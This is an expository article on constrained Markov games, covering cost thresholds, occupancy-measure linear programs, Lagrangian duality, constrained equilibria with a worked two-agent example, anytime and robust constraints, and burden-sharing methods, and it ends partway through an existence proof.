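# Constrained Markov Games and Equilibria Among Constrained Agents

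## What a constrained Markov game is

A constrained Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents that act over time in a shared environment. Each agent collects its own rewards, and certain expected costs must stay below set thresholds. The model combines the Markov game, in which several agents jointly affect how an environment changes, with the constrained Markov decision process, in which a single decision maker seeks reward under limits on cost. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, credit the definition to Altman and Shwartz (2000). *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) presents these games as the formal basis of safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error and must respect safety limits.

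Constrained Markov games are typically used to model wireless networks. In *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*, Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008) consider mobile terminals that transmit simultaneously to one base station. Each terminal sets its power to send as much information as it can, subject to a limit on its average power, and its signal interferes with all the others. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) consider cars that try to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. Jordan and colleagues mention teams of robots, and in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025) give the example of countries under a joint cap on greenhouse emissions.

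In any of these cases, one could drop the threshold and subtract a penalty from the reward instead, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, observe that there is no straightforward relation between a penalty weight and the behaviour of the resulting policy, so a designer who knows what collision rate is acceptable still has to search for the weight that produces it. With a threshold, the designer can specify that rate directly.

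### One agent with a cost threshold

Start with one agent and no constraint. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A. At each step t the agent sees the state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and collects a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ), which depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action. The starting state follows a distribution μ, and the process runs for H steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action at each step and state, and its value is the expected total reward:

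V(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Some authors let the process run forever and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. Altman and colleagues use the long-run average, and Jordan and colleagues let the process stop at random, which works much like discounting. The ideas below carry over to all of these with small changes.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a threshold α to an ordinary Markov decision process. The expected total cost of a policy π is C(π) = E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ], and the task is to maximise V(π) over policies with C(π) ≤ α. Policies that meet the threshold are called feasible. If there are several costs, each has its own threshold.

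The constraint limits an average over runs, so a single run may well exceed it. In one of Alatur and colleagues' experiments, two agents crossed a small grid, each collision had a cost of 1, and the threshold was 0.1. Under the resulting policy, the agents collided with probability 0.1, which satisfies the constraint. Guaranteeing that no run contains a collision requires a threshold of zero or a different model.

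Without a threshold, some policy that never randomizes is optimal from every starting state. With even one threshold, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts, as a two-state example from the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. In the left state the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1. In the right state it can only stay, for a reward of 1. A second score, whose average must not fall below zero, equals the reward except that moving right scores −1. Suppose only the first step counts and the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. Always moving right violates the constraint because it brings the average second score to −1/2. Always staying satisfies the constraint but earns an average reward of only 1/4. The best policy stays on the left with probability 2/3, which brings the second score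 to exactly zero and earns 1/2. That probability changes with the starting distribution.

Alatur and colleagues devised an even smaller problem, with one state and one step. They meant it for two agents, but it helps to begin with a single controller who sets two switches, each to 1 or 2:

| | Second switch at 1 | Second switch at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First switch at 1 | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
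| First switch at 2 | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

The threshold on expected cost is 1/2. The best setting for the controller is (2,2), but the threshold allows it only half the time. The next best is (1,1), so the optimal policy picks (2,2) or (1,1) with equal probability, earning 3.5 on average at an expected cost of exactly 1/2.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Finding that answer took no effort because the controller had one decision to make. Over many steps the problem looks much worse, since the probability of a path multiplies the policy's choices at every step along it, and V(π) is then not a concave function of π. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair:

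dₜ(s, a) = probability that sₜ = s and aₜ = a

Expected reward is linear in these numbers, V(π) = Σ dₜ(s, a) r(s, a), with the sum over all steps, states and actions. Expected cost is linear in the same way.

Which tables of numbers d are the occupancy measure of some policy? Exactly those that are nonnegative and conserve probability:

- at the first step, Σₐ d₁(s, a) = μ(s) for every state s;
- afterwards, Σₐ dₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛₐ dₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), so that what flows into a state equals what leaves it.

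The policy recovered from such a table takes action a in state s at step t with probability dₜ(s, a) / Σₐ′ dₜ(s, a′). If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches s at step t, so any choice of action there will do.

These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a body with flat faces. The cost threshold adds one more linear inequality, and the occupancy measures that satisfy it still form a convex polytope, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for the finite-horizon case. Maximising a linear function over a polytope is a linear program, a standard problem with efficient solvers. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) writes the constrained problem in this form. At least without the cost constraint, a policy within ε of the best value also corresponds to a solution of the linear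 program within ε of the best, and vice versa (*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, 2026).

This works because the controller can randomize. If it can use only deterministic policies, deciding whether any of them is feasible becomes NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this by encoding the search for a route that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once.

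To see what convexity means here, suppose a coin toss before the first step selects one of two policies, which is then followed until the end. The occupancy measure of this procedure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. Dividing as above gives an ordinary policy with the same averages that randomizes afresh at each step and needs no initial coin toss.

### Putting a price on cost

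The other standard approach removes the constraint and charges for cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ(α − C(π))

For a fixed λ this is an unconstrained problem with reward r − λc, plus a constant. D(λ) denotes its best value, and P(α) denotes the best constrained value at threshold α. A feasible policy has α − C(π) ≥ 0, so the extra term never lowers its value, and therefore D(λ) ≥ P(α). The multiplier method minimizes D(λ) over λ. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and P(α).

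With one agent the gap is zero, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint strictly (Slater's condition). Paternain and colleagues prove this from convexity. If we average the best occupancy measures for two thresholds, the result is also an occupancy measure. Its cost is at most the average of the two thresholds, and its reward is the average of the two rewards. So P is a concave function of the threshold, and some straight line touches its graph at α and lies nowhere below it. Slater's condition keeps α away from the edge of the range of achievable costs, where this line could be vertical. Let λ\* be the line's slope. A policy π with cost C(π) earns at most P(C(π)), which is at most P(α) + λ\*(C(π) − α). Rearranging gives L(π, λ\*) ≤ P(α) for every policy, so the gap is zero. Finite problems have a shorter proof. The multipliers are variables of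 the dual linear program, which *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out, and a solvable linear program has the same value as its dual.

This holds in the two-switch example. Raising the threshold α moves probability from (1,1) to (2,2) and adds one unit of reward per unit of threshold, so P(α) = 3 + α, which has slope 1. D(λ) = max(3, 4 − λ) + λ/2 reaches its minimum of 3.5 at λ = 1, which matches the slope.

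Slack in the constraint also limits how large the multiplier λ\* can be. If a policy earns V and its cost is ξ below the threshold, then λ\* is at most (P(α) − V)/ξ. Always playing (1,1) gives a bound of (3.5 − 3)/0.5 = 1, which here equals λ\*. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind, 2/(ξ(1 − γ)), for discounted rewards between 0 and 1.

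Even when the duality gap is zero, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the right multiplier can break the constraint. At λ = 1, the settings (1,1) and (2,2) are both worth 3 after the penalty, so every mixture of them maximises the Lagrangian, including the policy that always plays (2,2) and breaks the constraint. Something other than the multiplier must therefore determine the mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right multiplier yields the right policy tempting but seriously flawed.

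### Several agents

In a constrained Markov game each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ and its own reward function rᵢ. All agents see the same state, and the rewards, costs and transitions depend on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). In full, the game is the tuple

(N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {rᵢ}, {cᵢⱼ}, {αᵢⱼ}, μ, H)

where N is the set of agents, and cᵢⱼ and αᵢⱼ are the cost function and threshold of agent i's j-th constraint. A joint policy π gives agent i the expected reward Vᵢ(π) and the expected costs Cᵢⱼ(π), with the same formulas as before. It is feasible if Cᵢⱼ(π) ≤ αᵢⱼ for every agent and every constraint.

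An own constraint, such as a mobile terminal's power limit, binds only one agent, though its cost may depend on what the others do. A shared constraint, such as a cap on total emissions, is a single limit on the joint policy that binds every agent. Sign conventions vary across the literature. Ni and colleagues require constraint values to stay above their thresholds, and Jordan and colleagues minimise what they call rewards, so it is worth checking the direction of an inequality before using a theorem from another paper.

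With several agents, it matters whether they randomize independently. In a product policy they do, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. In a correlated policy, their choices may depend on a common signal, and any distribution over joint actions is possible. Two agents could each control one of the two switches, both receive the reward, and share the cost limit. If both see the same coin flip, they can still play (2,2) on heads and (1,1) on tails, and earn 3.5.

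Without a common coin, the two agents cannot play (1,1) half the time and (2,2) the other half. Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays action 2, and q the same for agent 2. The agents would need pq = 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2. These equations imply p + q = 1, which makes pq at most 1/4, a contradiction. The policies "always (1,1)" and "always (2,2)" are both product policies, but their average is not a product policy. The occupancy measures of product policies therefore do not form a convex set, and the single controller's linear program can no longer be used for the agents as a group.

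If the other agents hold their policies fixed, agent i can average them out of its rewards, costs and transition probabilities, which leaves a constrained Markov decision process with one decision maker. With q fixed, agent 1 earns 3 − q from action 1 at no cost, and 2 + 2q from action 2 at a cost of q. Altman and colleagues compute an agent's best response this way, using a linear program over its own occupancy measure.

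### Equilibrium under constraints

Agents with different rewards will not usually agree on a best joint policy, so the usual aim is an equilibrium. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible product policy π\* such that, for every agent i,

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π\*)

for every policy πᵢ that keeps agent i's constraints satisfied while the others go on playing π\*₋ᵢ. Here π\*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all agents except i. In an ε-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium, a deviation of this kind may gain up to ε. In the definitions of Alatur and colleagues and of Jordan and colleagues, the tolerance applies to the reward alone, and the policy itself must still be feasible.

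The restriction to feasible deviations matters a lot. Suppose agent 1 always plays action 2 and agent 2 plays it half the time. Both earn 3. Agent 2 could raise the common reward to 4 by always playing action 2, but this would raise the cost from 1/2 to 1 and violate the constraint. The deviation therefore does not count, and the pair is an equilibrium. An agent in a constrained equilibrium may thus have a very profitable move that only the constraint rules out, and the definition gives no reason to expect the equilibrium to be stable if the agent does not respect the constraint.

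The corresponding notion for correlated policies is the constrained correlated equilibrium, which Ni and colleagues define as a feasible policy in which any change that one agent makes to its recommended actions is either unprofitable or infeasible. The coin policy qualifies. An agent whose signal recommends action 1 knows that the other agent plays 1, so its payoff would drop from 3 to 2 if it switched. When the coin lands the other way, switching would lower its payoff from 4 to 2.

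### All the equilibria of the example

The two-agent game is small enough to solve completely. Weighting the four cells of the table by their probabilities gives the common reward

3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q + 2p(1 − q) + 4pq = 3 − p − q + 3pq

and the cost pq, which must not exceed 1/2. For fixed q, the reward changes at the rate 3q − 1 as p rises. Agent 1's best responses follow:

- If q is below 1/3, the rate is negative and the best choice is p = 0.
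- If q equals 1/3, the rate is zero, and every p is equally good and feasible.
- If q is above 1/3, agent 1 raises p as far as the constraint permits: to 1 if q is at most 1/2, and to 1/(2q) if q is larger.

Agent 2's best responses to p are the same with p and q swapped. In an equilibrium, each probability is a best response to the other. If q is below 1/3, agent 1's best response is p = 0, and agent 2's best response to that is q = 0, so the only equilibrium in this range is p = q = 0. If q is exactly 1/3, p must also be 1/3, because agent 2's best response is q = 0 to any smaller p and at least 1/2 to any larger p. If q is between 1/3 and 1/2, agent 1's best response is p = 1, but agent 2's best response to that is q = 1/2, so this range has no equilibrium. If q is at least 1/2, the equilibria are the points on the curve pq = 1/2.

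| Equilibrium | Common reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| p = q = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| p = q = 1/3 | 8/3, about 2.667 | 1/9 |
| pq = 1/2, with p and q between 1/2 and 1 | 4.5 − (p + q), from 3 to about 3.086 | 1/2 |

The reward on the curve is highest where p + q is smallest, at p = q = 1/√2, where it equals 4.5 − √2. It falls to 3 at the two ends, where one agent always plays action 2.

Without the constraint, the game would have three equilibria: the first two rows of the table and p = q = 1, with a reward of 4. The threshold replaces that last point with a curve of equilibria. Along the curve, both agents could do better by moving towards the middle, but one would have to lower its probability before the other could raise its own, and an agent that lowers its probability alone loses reward.

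Approximate equilibria are easy to find here too. At p = q = 1/2 the reward is 2.75, and the best feasible deviation, to a probability of 1, raises it to 3. So the pair is a 0.25-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium, and it leaves half of the cost allowance unused.

### Potential games

The example belongs to a class of games that are easier to handle than most. A Markov potential game has a single function Φ of the joint policy that records every agent's gain from a unilateral change:

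Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and all policies. If all agents have the same reward, Φ is simply their common value. The class also contains games with conflicting interests, such as traffic congestion, where each driver cares about its own travel time. The agents themselves typically do not know Φ.

With shared constraints, Alatur and colleagues prove that any feasible policy that maximises Φ is a constrained Nash equilibrium. If an agent could gain from a feasible deviation, that deviation would raise Φ by the same amount and stay within the feasible set, contradicting the maximum. An equilibrium can therefore be found by solving a single optimisation problem, whose solution in the example is p = q = 1/√2. An equilibrium need not maximise Φ, however. The point p = q = 1/3 is also an equilibrium, but the common reward rises if both agents increase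 their probabilities together.

With a multiplier λ for the constraint, the Lagrangian is Φ(π) + λ(α − C(π)); if there are several constraints, the second term is summed over them. For a fixed λ, this is again the potential function of a game, but an unconstrained one in which each agent's reward is rᵢ − λc. For the two agents, the best multiplier is still 1 and the resulting value is still 3.5. No feasible product policy earns more than 4.5 − √2, so the game has a duality gap of √2 − 1, about 0.41.

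## Choosing how to write the constraints

The condition pq ≤ 1/2 is one way to write the cost limit of the two-agent game. A modeller could also assign the limit to one agent or apply it to every run, which would change the equilibria.

### Own or shared constraints

An energy budget usually calls for an own constraint, since each robot drains its own battery. A collision limit usually calls for a shared constraint, since a collision involves two robots. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the example of two cars that each follow a planned path. At every time step, the cars must be at least a distance r apart with probability at least 1 − δ.

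How a constraint is written determines which deviations count. Suppose the limit pq ≤ 1/2 belonged to agent 1 alone, and agent 2 could ignore it. Whenever p exceeded 1/3, agent 2 would always play action 2, and agent 1 would have to lower p to 1/2 to stay within its limit. The only equilibrium left on the curve pq = 1/2 would be the end point p = 1/2, q = 1. The equilibria at p = q = 0 and p = q = 1/3, which are not on the curve, would also remain. A modeller who writes a collision limit as one car's own constraint therefore gives the other car the right of way, perhaps without meaning to.

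A shared constraint can limit the agents' combined costs even when each agent's costs are measured separately, as the global constraints do in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024).

### Whose actions cause the cost

A cost can depend on one agent's action or on the joint action. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, uses costs that depend only on the state and the agent's own action. An agent still doesn't fully control its own compliance, because other agents can influence the state. For example, if a robot incurs a cost for standing in a hazard zone, another robot may push it there. For an agent's expected cost to depend only on its own policy, the other agents must be unable to affect its state.

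When the cost depends on the joint action, each agent's set of feasible policies depends on how the other agents behave. In the example, agent 1 may always play action 2 if q is at most 1/2, but at most half the time if q is 1. An agent's policy can therefore become infeasible because another agent changed its own. This dependence also makes it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists.

A modeller can sometimes avoid this by splitting a joint limit into separate ones. Here, each agent's own use of action 2 can be limited by requiring p ≤ a and q ≤ b, where ab = 1/2. Any pair of choices within these limits also satisfies the original constraint. Each agent still wants to play action 2 as often as possible once the other plays it more than a third of the time, so the only equilibrium left on the curve is p = a, q = b. With a = b = 1/√2, this is the best point on the curve. But the modeller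 has to know the game well enough to choose the split in advance, and neither agent can play action 2 beyond its own limit when the other plays it less than its limit allows.

### Limits on the average or on every run

A threshold on expected cost allows high-cost runs as long as low-cost runs balance them. There are several stricter options. A chance constraint limits the probability of a high-cost run. An almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of every run that can occur, and an anytime constraint limits the running total at every step of every such run. The last two differ only if costs can be negative. For example, if recharging counts as a negative cost, an almost-sure constraint allows a robot to run out of power at noon as long as it ends the day with power to spare, while an anytime constraint does not.

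McMahan (2025), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, brings anytime constraints to Markov games. Agent i has a budget Bᵢ, and a joint policy is feasible if

Pr( cᵢ,₁ + … + cᵢ,ₕ ≤ Bᵢ for every agent i and every step h ) = 1

An anytime-constrained equilibrium is a feasible joint policy in which no agent can gain by a feasible deviation. Each agent has its own budget, but the budgets work like shared constraints in that a deviation is feasible only if it keeps every agent within budget.

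In the two-agent game, an anytime budget of 1/2 rules out (2,2), because playing it once has a cost of 1. The only equilibrium is then (1,1), with a reward of 3, and the coin policy that earned 3.5 is infeasible. A budget of 1 rules out nothing. If the agents instead play the game twice with a total budget of 1, they can play (2,2) at most once.

The actions an agent may take in the second round now depend on what happened in the first, which the original state does not record. The solution is to add the accumulated cost to the state, which *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) did for a single agent. The new state is a pair (s, c̄), where c̄ lists each agent's cost so far. The budget then determines which joint actions are available in each state. A joint action is available if every state it can lead to also has an available joint action, and so on to the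 end of the run. McMahan's algorithm builds the tree of reachable pairs and removes the branches that run out of available joint actions before the end.

The larger game has one unusual feature. With an accumulated cost of 1, either agent may play action 2 in the second round, but they may not both do so. The available joint actions are (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), and no pair of individual action sets produces that list. Standard solution methods expect each agent to have an action set of its own. McMahan instead solves each stage with a linear program, which looks for probabilities σ(a) over the available joint actions such that, for every agent i and every alternative action aᵢ′,

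Σₐ σ(a) [ uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

Here uᵢ is the agent's current reward plus its expected future reward. For unavailable joint actions, uᵢ equals −∞, so the program ignores deviations that lead to them. The solutions are coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent must decide whether to deviate before it sees its recommended action. A similar program finds correlated equilibria.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In the second round, if the agents have already spent the budget, the program allows only (1,1), worth 3. If they have spent nothing, they can play (2,2), worth 4. Adding these values to the first-round rewards gives 3 + 4 = 7 for (1,1), 2 + 4 = 6 for (1,2) and (2,1), and 4 + 3 = 7 for (2,2). The agents can therefore play (2,2) first and (1,1) second. They earn 3.5 per round, as much as with the coin, and no run exceeds the budget.

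McMahan proves that a correlated equilibrium of this kind exists whenever any feasible policy does, and a Nash equilibrium whenever a feasible product policy does. But finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, even with two agents, one state, two joint actions and whole-number costs. To see why, suppose that the joint action at each step t determines which agent incurs a cost xₜ, and that each agent's budget is half the total. A feasible policy exists exactly if the numbers xₜ can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they can is a well-known NP-complete problem.

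That problem is easy when the numbers are small, because few different sums can occur. Similarly, the running time here is polynomial in the size of the game and in the number of different accumulated costs within the budgets. For a fixed number of agents, the whole computation takes polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows at most logarithmically with the size of the game. Counting constraints require especially little computation. For example, *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) limits how many times each of two players may act, so the state needs only one small counter per player.

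If the costs have many digits, one can round them down to multiples of ε/H. Rounding underestimates each step's cost by less than ε/H, so the true total over H steps exceeds the budget by at most ε. The running time is then polynomial again, provided the largest possible cost is not enormous, but it grows like (1/ε)ⁿ for n agents. For one agent, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the approach to give polynomial-time approximations for expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints and their anytime variants.

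All of these polynomial-time results for games concern correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Enlarging the state also works for a Nash equilibrium, but it requires a separate method for finding a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. An anytime constraint also requires more of the agents, who must all know the accumulated costs and have some way to avoid choosing a forbidden combination of actions. Agents that learn separately and see only their own costs lack both.

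### Limits that hold even if the model is wrong

Every constraint so far depends on the transition probabilities P. If the modeller has estimated them badly, a policy that meets its threshold under those estimates may exceed it in practice. A robust constraint replaces P with an uncertainty set, a collection of transition models the modeller considers possible, and must hold for every model in the set.

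Robustness can change which equilibrium is best. Suppose the cost of (2,2) in the example depends on what the environment does next. The modeller estimates it at 1 but can't rule out 1.25. The robust constraint is then 1.25pq ≤ 1/2, or pq ≤ 0.4. Every point on the new curve pq = 0.4 with p and q between 0.4 and 1 is still an equilibrium, with a reward of 4.2 − (p + q). The best of these points is p = q ≈ 0.632, which earns about 2.94. Always playing (1,1) earns 3, so the independent agents should now avoid action 2. With a common coin, they could still play (2,2) 40% of the time and (1,1) otherwise, earning 3.4.

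Robust Markov games without constraints have an established equilibrium concept. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024), each agent judges a policy by its worst case over that agent's own uncertainty set. This amounts to a game with 2n players, where each of the n agents has its own adversary that picks the transitions. The agents may therefore prepare for worst cases that could not all happen at once.

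Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, combine adversarial transitions with cost constraints. They call their solution concept a robust and feasible Nash equilibrium: the agents must respect their cost limits, and none may gain by deviating alone, when the transitions are adversarial. Computing one exactly is intractable. One source of difficulty in such problems is that the transition model that hurts an agent's reward most need not be the one that raises its cost most. If a single adversary has to choose one model for both, it can do no more damage than two adversaries that choose separately:

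min [V − λC] ≥ min V − λ max C

where the minima and the maximum range over the uncertainty set. The left side is easier to compute, because it involves only one combined reward, r − λc.

Chang and colleagues likewise replace the exact problem with a tractable one that bounds it from above. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that the relaxed problem has an equilibrium. The theorem concerns maps that assign a set of points to each point, such as the map from a joint policy to all the best responses to it. Under suitable continuity and convexity conditions, some joint policy is among its own best responses and is therefore an equilibrium. Their algorithm alternates between using robust dynamic programming to find policies for given multipliers and updating the multipliers. Where the relaxation is tight, the algorithm provably recovers an exact robust and feasible equilibrium.

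Tightness is a restrictive condition. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that robust constrained problems can have a duality gap even with a single agent, so multiplier methods may miss the best feasible policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for one agent under a single transition model, but their result does not cover the worst case over a set of models. The grid-world experiment by Chang and colleagues agreed with their theory and shows that the method can work on a small problem, though one still far from the autonomous driving that motivates it.

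For physical systems, the modeller may prefer to describe uncertainty as noise. In *Robustly Constrained Dynamic Games* (2025), each agent plans a trajectory and a rule for correcting errors, and both its own constraints and the shared ones must hold under the worst possible noise. This combines two of the strict choices above, since the limits apply to every run and to every disturbance within the assumed bounds.

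### Who holds back under a shared constraint

A shared constraint often leaves many equilibria, which differ in how much each agent gives up. At the end of the curve where p = 1/2 and q = 1, agent 1 gives up action 2 half the time and agent 2 gives up nothing. At the other end, the roles are reversed. The constraint holds with equality at every point on the curve, so it doesn't single out one of these equilibria.

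One way to choose is to compare the agents' multipliers. For each unit that agent 1 raised p beyond the curve, it would gain 3q − 1 and add q to the cost. Its multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost that would cancel this gain, λ₁ = (3q − 1)/q = 3 − 1/q. For agent 2, it is λ₂ = 3 − 1/p. In the middle of the curve, both multipliers equal 3 − √2, about 1.59. Towards the end where only agent 1 holds back, λ₁ rises to 2 and λ₂ falls to 1.

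In 1965 J. B. Rosen introduced normalized equilibria, which fix the ratios between the agents' multipliers. Requiring equal multipliers selects p = q = 1/√2 from the curve, which is also where the common reward is highest. The other two equilibria, p = q = 0 and p = q = 1/3, also meet this requirement, because the constraint is slack there and both multipliers are zero.

Equal multipliers are not necessarily fair, since each multiplier is measured in units of that agent's reward. If we double all of agent 2's rewards, its best responses and the equilibria stay the same, but λ₂ doubles. The multipliers are then equal at p = 1/2 and q = 1, where agent 1 carries the whole burden. Ren and Kamgarpour assume a common multiplier when they infer drivers' goals from observed behaviour, to tell whether a car turned sharply because of its planned path or because of the collision constraint. If the drivers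 weighed the constraint differently from one another, this method could attribute a turn to the wrong cause.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, propose to learn the ratios. Their motivating example has two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one of them with an urgent package. Either robot could yield, but the total loss is smaller if the one without the package does. Their method, LiRA, keeps a single multiplier λ, which rises when the shared cost exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. Each of the N agents has a share ρᵢ of the penalty, and the shares sum to 1. Agent i then learns from the reward

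rᵢ − Nλρᵢc

so equal shares give the usual penalty λc. The method adjusts the shares to increase welfare, the sum of the agents' original rewards.

A small game from the same work shows the effect of the shares ρᵢ. Each agent picks a number uᵢ, and its loss is half the squared distance from uᵢ to its favourite number bᵢ. The favourites add up to B, but a shared constraint caps the total at S < B. In the normalized equilibrium, uᵢ = bᵢ − (B − S)ρᵢ, so each agent lowers its number by its share of the excess B − S. Welfare is highest when each agent's share is inversely proportional to its weight in the welfare function, so equal shares are best when all agents count equally.

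Cao and colleagues prove more generally that each set of shares selects one equilibrium, and that as the shares change, welfare varies but the active constraints stay exactly at their budgets. The proof assumes that each agent's reward is concave in its own choice, that the shared costs are convex, and that a monotonicity condition rules out multiple solutions for the same shares. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate these assumptions. The two-agent game also violates them, because its cost pq is not jointly convex in p and q. Independent randomization multiplies probabilities in this way, so we should expect that the theorem often won't apply to Markov games.

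To choose the shares, LiRA copies the current state of training several times and continues each copy for a few updates. It uses the results to estimate how changing the shares would affect welfare, adjusts the shares, then discards the copies and resumes the real training. Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four simulated tasks: energy use in three buildings (CityLearn), an inventory network with 400 products (MABIM), harvesting of a common resource (Harvest) and driving (MetaDrive). They compared it with equal shares and with a separately learned multiplier for each agent.

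| Task | Agents | Welfare: equal shares | Welfare: separate multipliers | Welfare: learned shares | Shared cost: equal shares | Shared cost: learned shares | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn (welfare in thousands, cost in kWh) | 3 | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.44 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| MABIM (both in millions) | 400 | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 | 21.51 | 21.30 | 20.35 |
| Harvest | 7 | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 | 33.24 | 36.82 | 68 |
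| MetaDrive (cost in events per 1,000 steps) | 4 | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 | 1.017 | 0.890 | 1.00 |

Learned shares had the highest average welfare in every task. In CityLearn, the separate multipliers started equal and all responded to the same district-wide cost, so they stayed equal and made no difference. The evidence for learned shares is thin, however, because each task had only three training seeds (six for MetaDrive), and the gain over equal shares was always smaller than the standard deviation of the equal-share results. In MABIM, every method exceeded the budget for the first cost, though the second cost stayed within its budget. In Harvest, the agents used only about half of their allowance, so the theorem about active constraints can't explain the gain.

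CityLearn fits the theory best, since the cost ended up almost exactly at the budget. In one episode that Cao and colleagues examined closely, two buildings that had been cooling too much received shares of 0.395 and 0.387, while the third, which tended to be too warm, received 0.218. All three then used less electricity, and the first building's comfort improved greatly. But if a building can improve its own comfort by using less electricity, the buildings are not in an equilibrium, because that change is both profitable and feasible. The larger penalty seems to have corrected a building that had not yet learned to act in its own interest, which is useful but is not a choice among equilibria.

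The gain also depended on the method's settings. Cao and colleagues varied the number of copies, the number of updates per copy and how fast the shares change, one at a time. Of the six alternatives they tried in CityLearn, three gave lower welfare than equal shares, and all six exceeded the grid budget on average.

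## Checking that an equilibrium exists

Choosing among equilibria presupposes that one exists, and some constrained games have none. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, such as their probabilities of helping each other. Helping takes effort, so agent i's reward is −xᵢ. Agent 1's own constraint requires x₂ ≥ 1/2, and agent 2's requires x₁ ≥ 1/2, so both numbers are at least 1/2 in every feasible pair. But agent 1's constraint does not depend on x₁, so agent 1 can always increase its reward by lowering x₁ to 0 while still satisfying its own constraint, which means that no feasible pair is an equilibrium.

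Neither agent can affect its own constraint here. If x₂ is below 1/2, agent 1 has no feasible choice, and otherwise all its choices are feasible. If both conditions were shared constraints, each agent would have to keep its own number at or above 1/2, and x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 would be an equilibrium.

### The Altman–Shwartz theorem

The strong Slater condition rules out such cases. It says that whatever the others do, each agent has a policy that meets its constraints with room to spare. More precisely, there is a margin ζ > 0 such that for every agent i and all policies π₋ᵢ of the others, some policy vᵢ satisfies

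Cᵢⱼ(vᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ αᵢⱼ − ζ for every constraint j.

Altman and Shwartz (2000) proved that a constrained Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a constrained Nash equilibrium if it satisfies a slightly stronger form of this condition, in which the same vᵢ must work for every π₋ᵢ. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2021) proves existence for discounted rewards and costs under the weaker form above, and its theorem also covers games with infinitely many states. Both theorems give stationary equilibrium policies, meaning that the action probabilities depend only on the current state.

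The theorem also covers shared constraints, since we can give each agent its own copy of the constraint. In the two-agent game with cost pq and threshold 1/2, either agent can keep the cost at zero by never playing action 2, whatever the other does. The strong Slater condition therefore holds with a margin of 1/2, so the theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium.

### The proof

The proof looks for a joint policy in which every agent already plays a best response. While the others' policies are fixed, agent i faces a constrained Markov decision process, whose reward r̄, costs c̄ⱼ and transition probabilities P̄ are averages over the others' actions. Its best responses solve a linear program. With a discount factor γ, and with total rewards and costs multiplied by 1 − γ, the program is to maximise Σ r̄(s, a) d(s, a) over all d ≥ 0 such that

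- Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′ₐ′ P̄(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every state s;
- Σ c̄ⱼ(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ αⱼ for every constraint j.
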